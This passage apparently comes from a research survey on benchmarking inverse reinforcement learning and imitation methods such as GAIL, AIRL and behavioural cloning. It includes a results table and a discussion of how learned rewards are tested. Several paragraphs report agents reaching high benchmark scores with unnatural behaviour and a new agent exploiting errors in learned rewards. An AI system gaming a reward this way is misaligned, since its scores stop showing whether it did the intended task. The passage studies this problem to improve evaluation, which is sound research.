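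The usual continuous-action tasks are the MuJoCo robots, and Gym-Robotics adds mazes and hand manipulation. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that its dataset uses version 4 of these environments while other common datasets use version 2, so scores copied from older papers may not be comparable. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a library, has 12 humanoid and skeletal bodies and measures how closely trajectories match.

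A high return on a humanoid task may not mean good imitation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied rewards written by language models and scored the agents trained on them with the benchmarks' own rewards. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75%, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well.

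Shared code removes some differences between implementations. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) is a library of seven algorithms, including maximum causal entropy IRL, AIRL, GAIL and behavioural cloning. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues benchmarked the library on robot tasks from seals, a companion suite with fixed-length episodes, so termination bias cannot affect the scores. The table gives mean returns with 95% intervals from five runs.

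| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | −22 ± 63 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 ± 123 | 3,446 ± 130 | 2,243 ± 20 | 2,512 ± 86 |
| GAIL | 2,126 ± 119 | 3,010 ± 157 | 2,671 ± 27 | 2,643 ± 98 |
| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3,444 ± 189 | 2,675 ± 24 | 722 ± 81 |
| Expert | 2,408 ± 110 | 3,465 ± 162 | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,673 ± 112 |

AIRL matched the expert on two robots and fell far short on the other two. Fu and colleagues had reported good results on a modified ant and had not tested Walker. Behavioural cloning scored higher than GAIL on HalfCheetah, and the intervals for their scores overlap on Ant. The benchmark does not test the recovered rewards.

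DERAIL uses small tasks that each isolate one ability. One is a version of Ziebart's shortcut example. Another tests continuous actions by having the agent trace a parabola. On the parabola task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert, and another did worse than random.

### What recent papers measure

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses much the same tasks. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares many methods on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, with five runs each. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses small discrete problems and MuJoCo robots with random safety penalties, also with five runs. The *imitation* library also remains in use, and *GRAIL* (2026) takes its versions of behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL from it for a discrete gridworld and a continuous robot arm.

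Independent comparisons are rarer and mostly concern imitation. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in one set-up and recommended considering non-adversarial methods first. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) compares six methods, including cloning, GAIL and SQIL, in labyrinths, but none is designed to return a reusable reward. No recent independent comparison seems to cover RAIRL, MD-AIRL, IQ-Learn and the maximum-likelihood methods together. The rankings in earlier sections therefore come mainly from papers that introduced one of the methods compared.

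There also seems to be no published count of how many papers that claim to recover rewards run a retraining test or report a reward distance. Two papers describe common practice but give no figures. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers usually trained a policy on the learned reward and examined its behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that researchers had mainly scored the policy trained alongside the reward.

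Evaluation differs among the methods in this report. The RAIRL paper reported that the retraining test failed on robots, the MD-AIRL paper published only imitation scores, and the PIRO paper tested the reward itself only on small problems. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* used retraining on some tasks, but for two harder manipulation tasks it checked only whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. A reward that passes this check can still have errors in situations that none of the trajectories reach, and a new agent may exploit those errors.

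Better imitation can even accompany a worse reward. McKinney and colleagues learned rewards from preference comparisons on HalfCheetah, varying the learner's total training from one million to eight million steps. Longer training raised the learner's own return but lowered the return of agents retrained on its reward. With eight million steps, the comparisons came mostly from good behaviour, so they gave the reward model little information about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with. The papers introducing AIRL and EvIL describe a similar problem in rewards learned from demonstrations.
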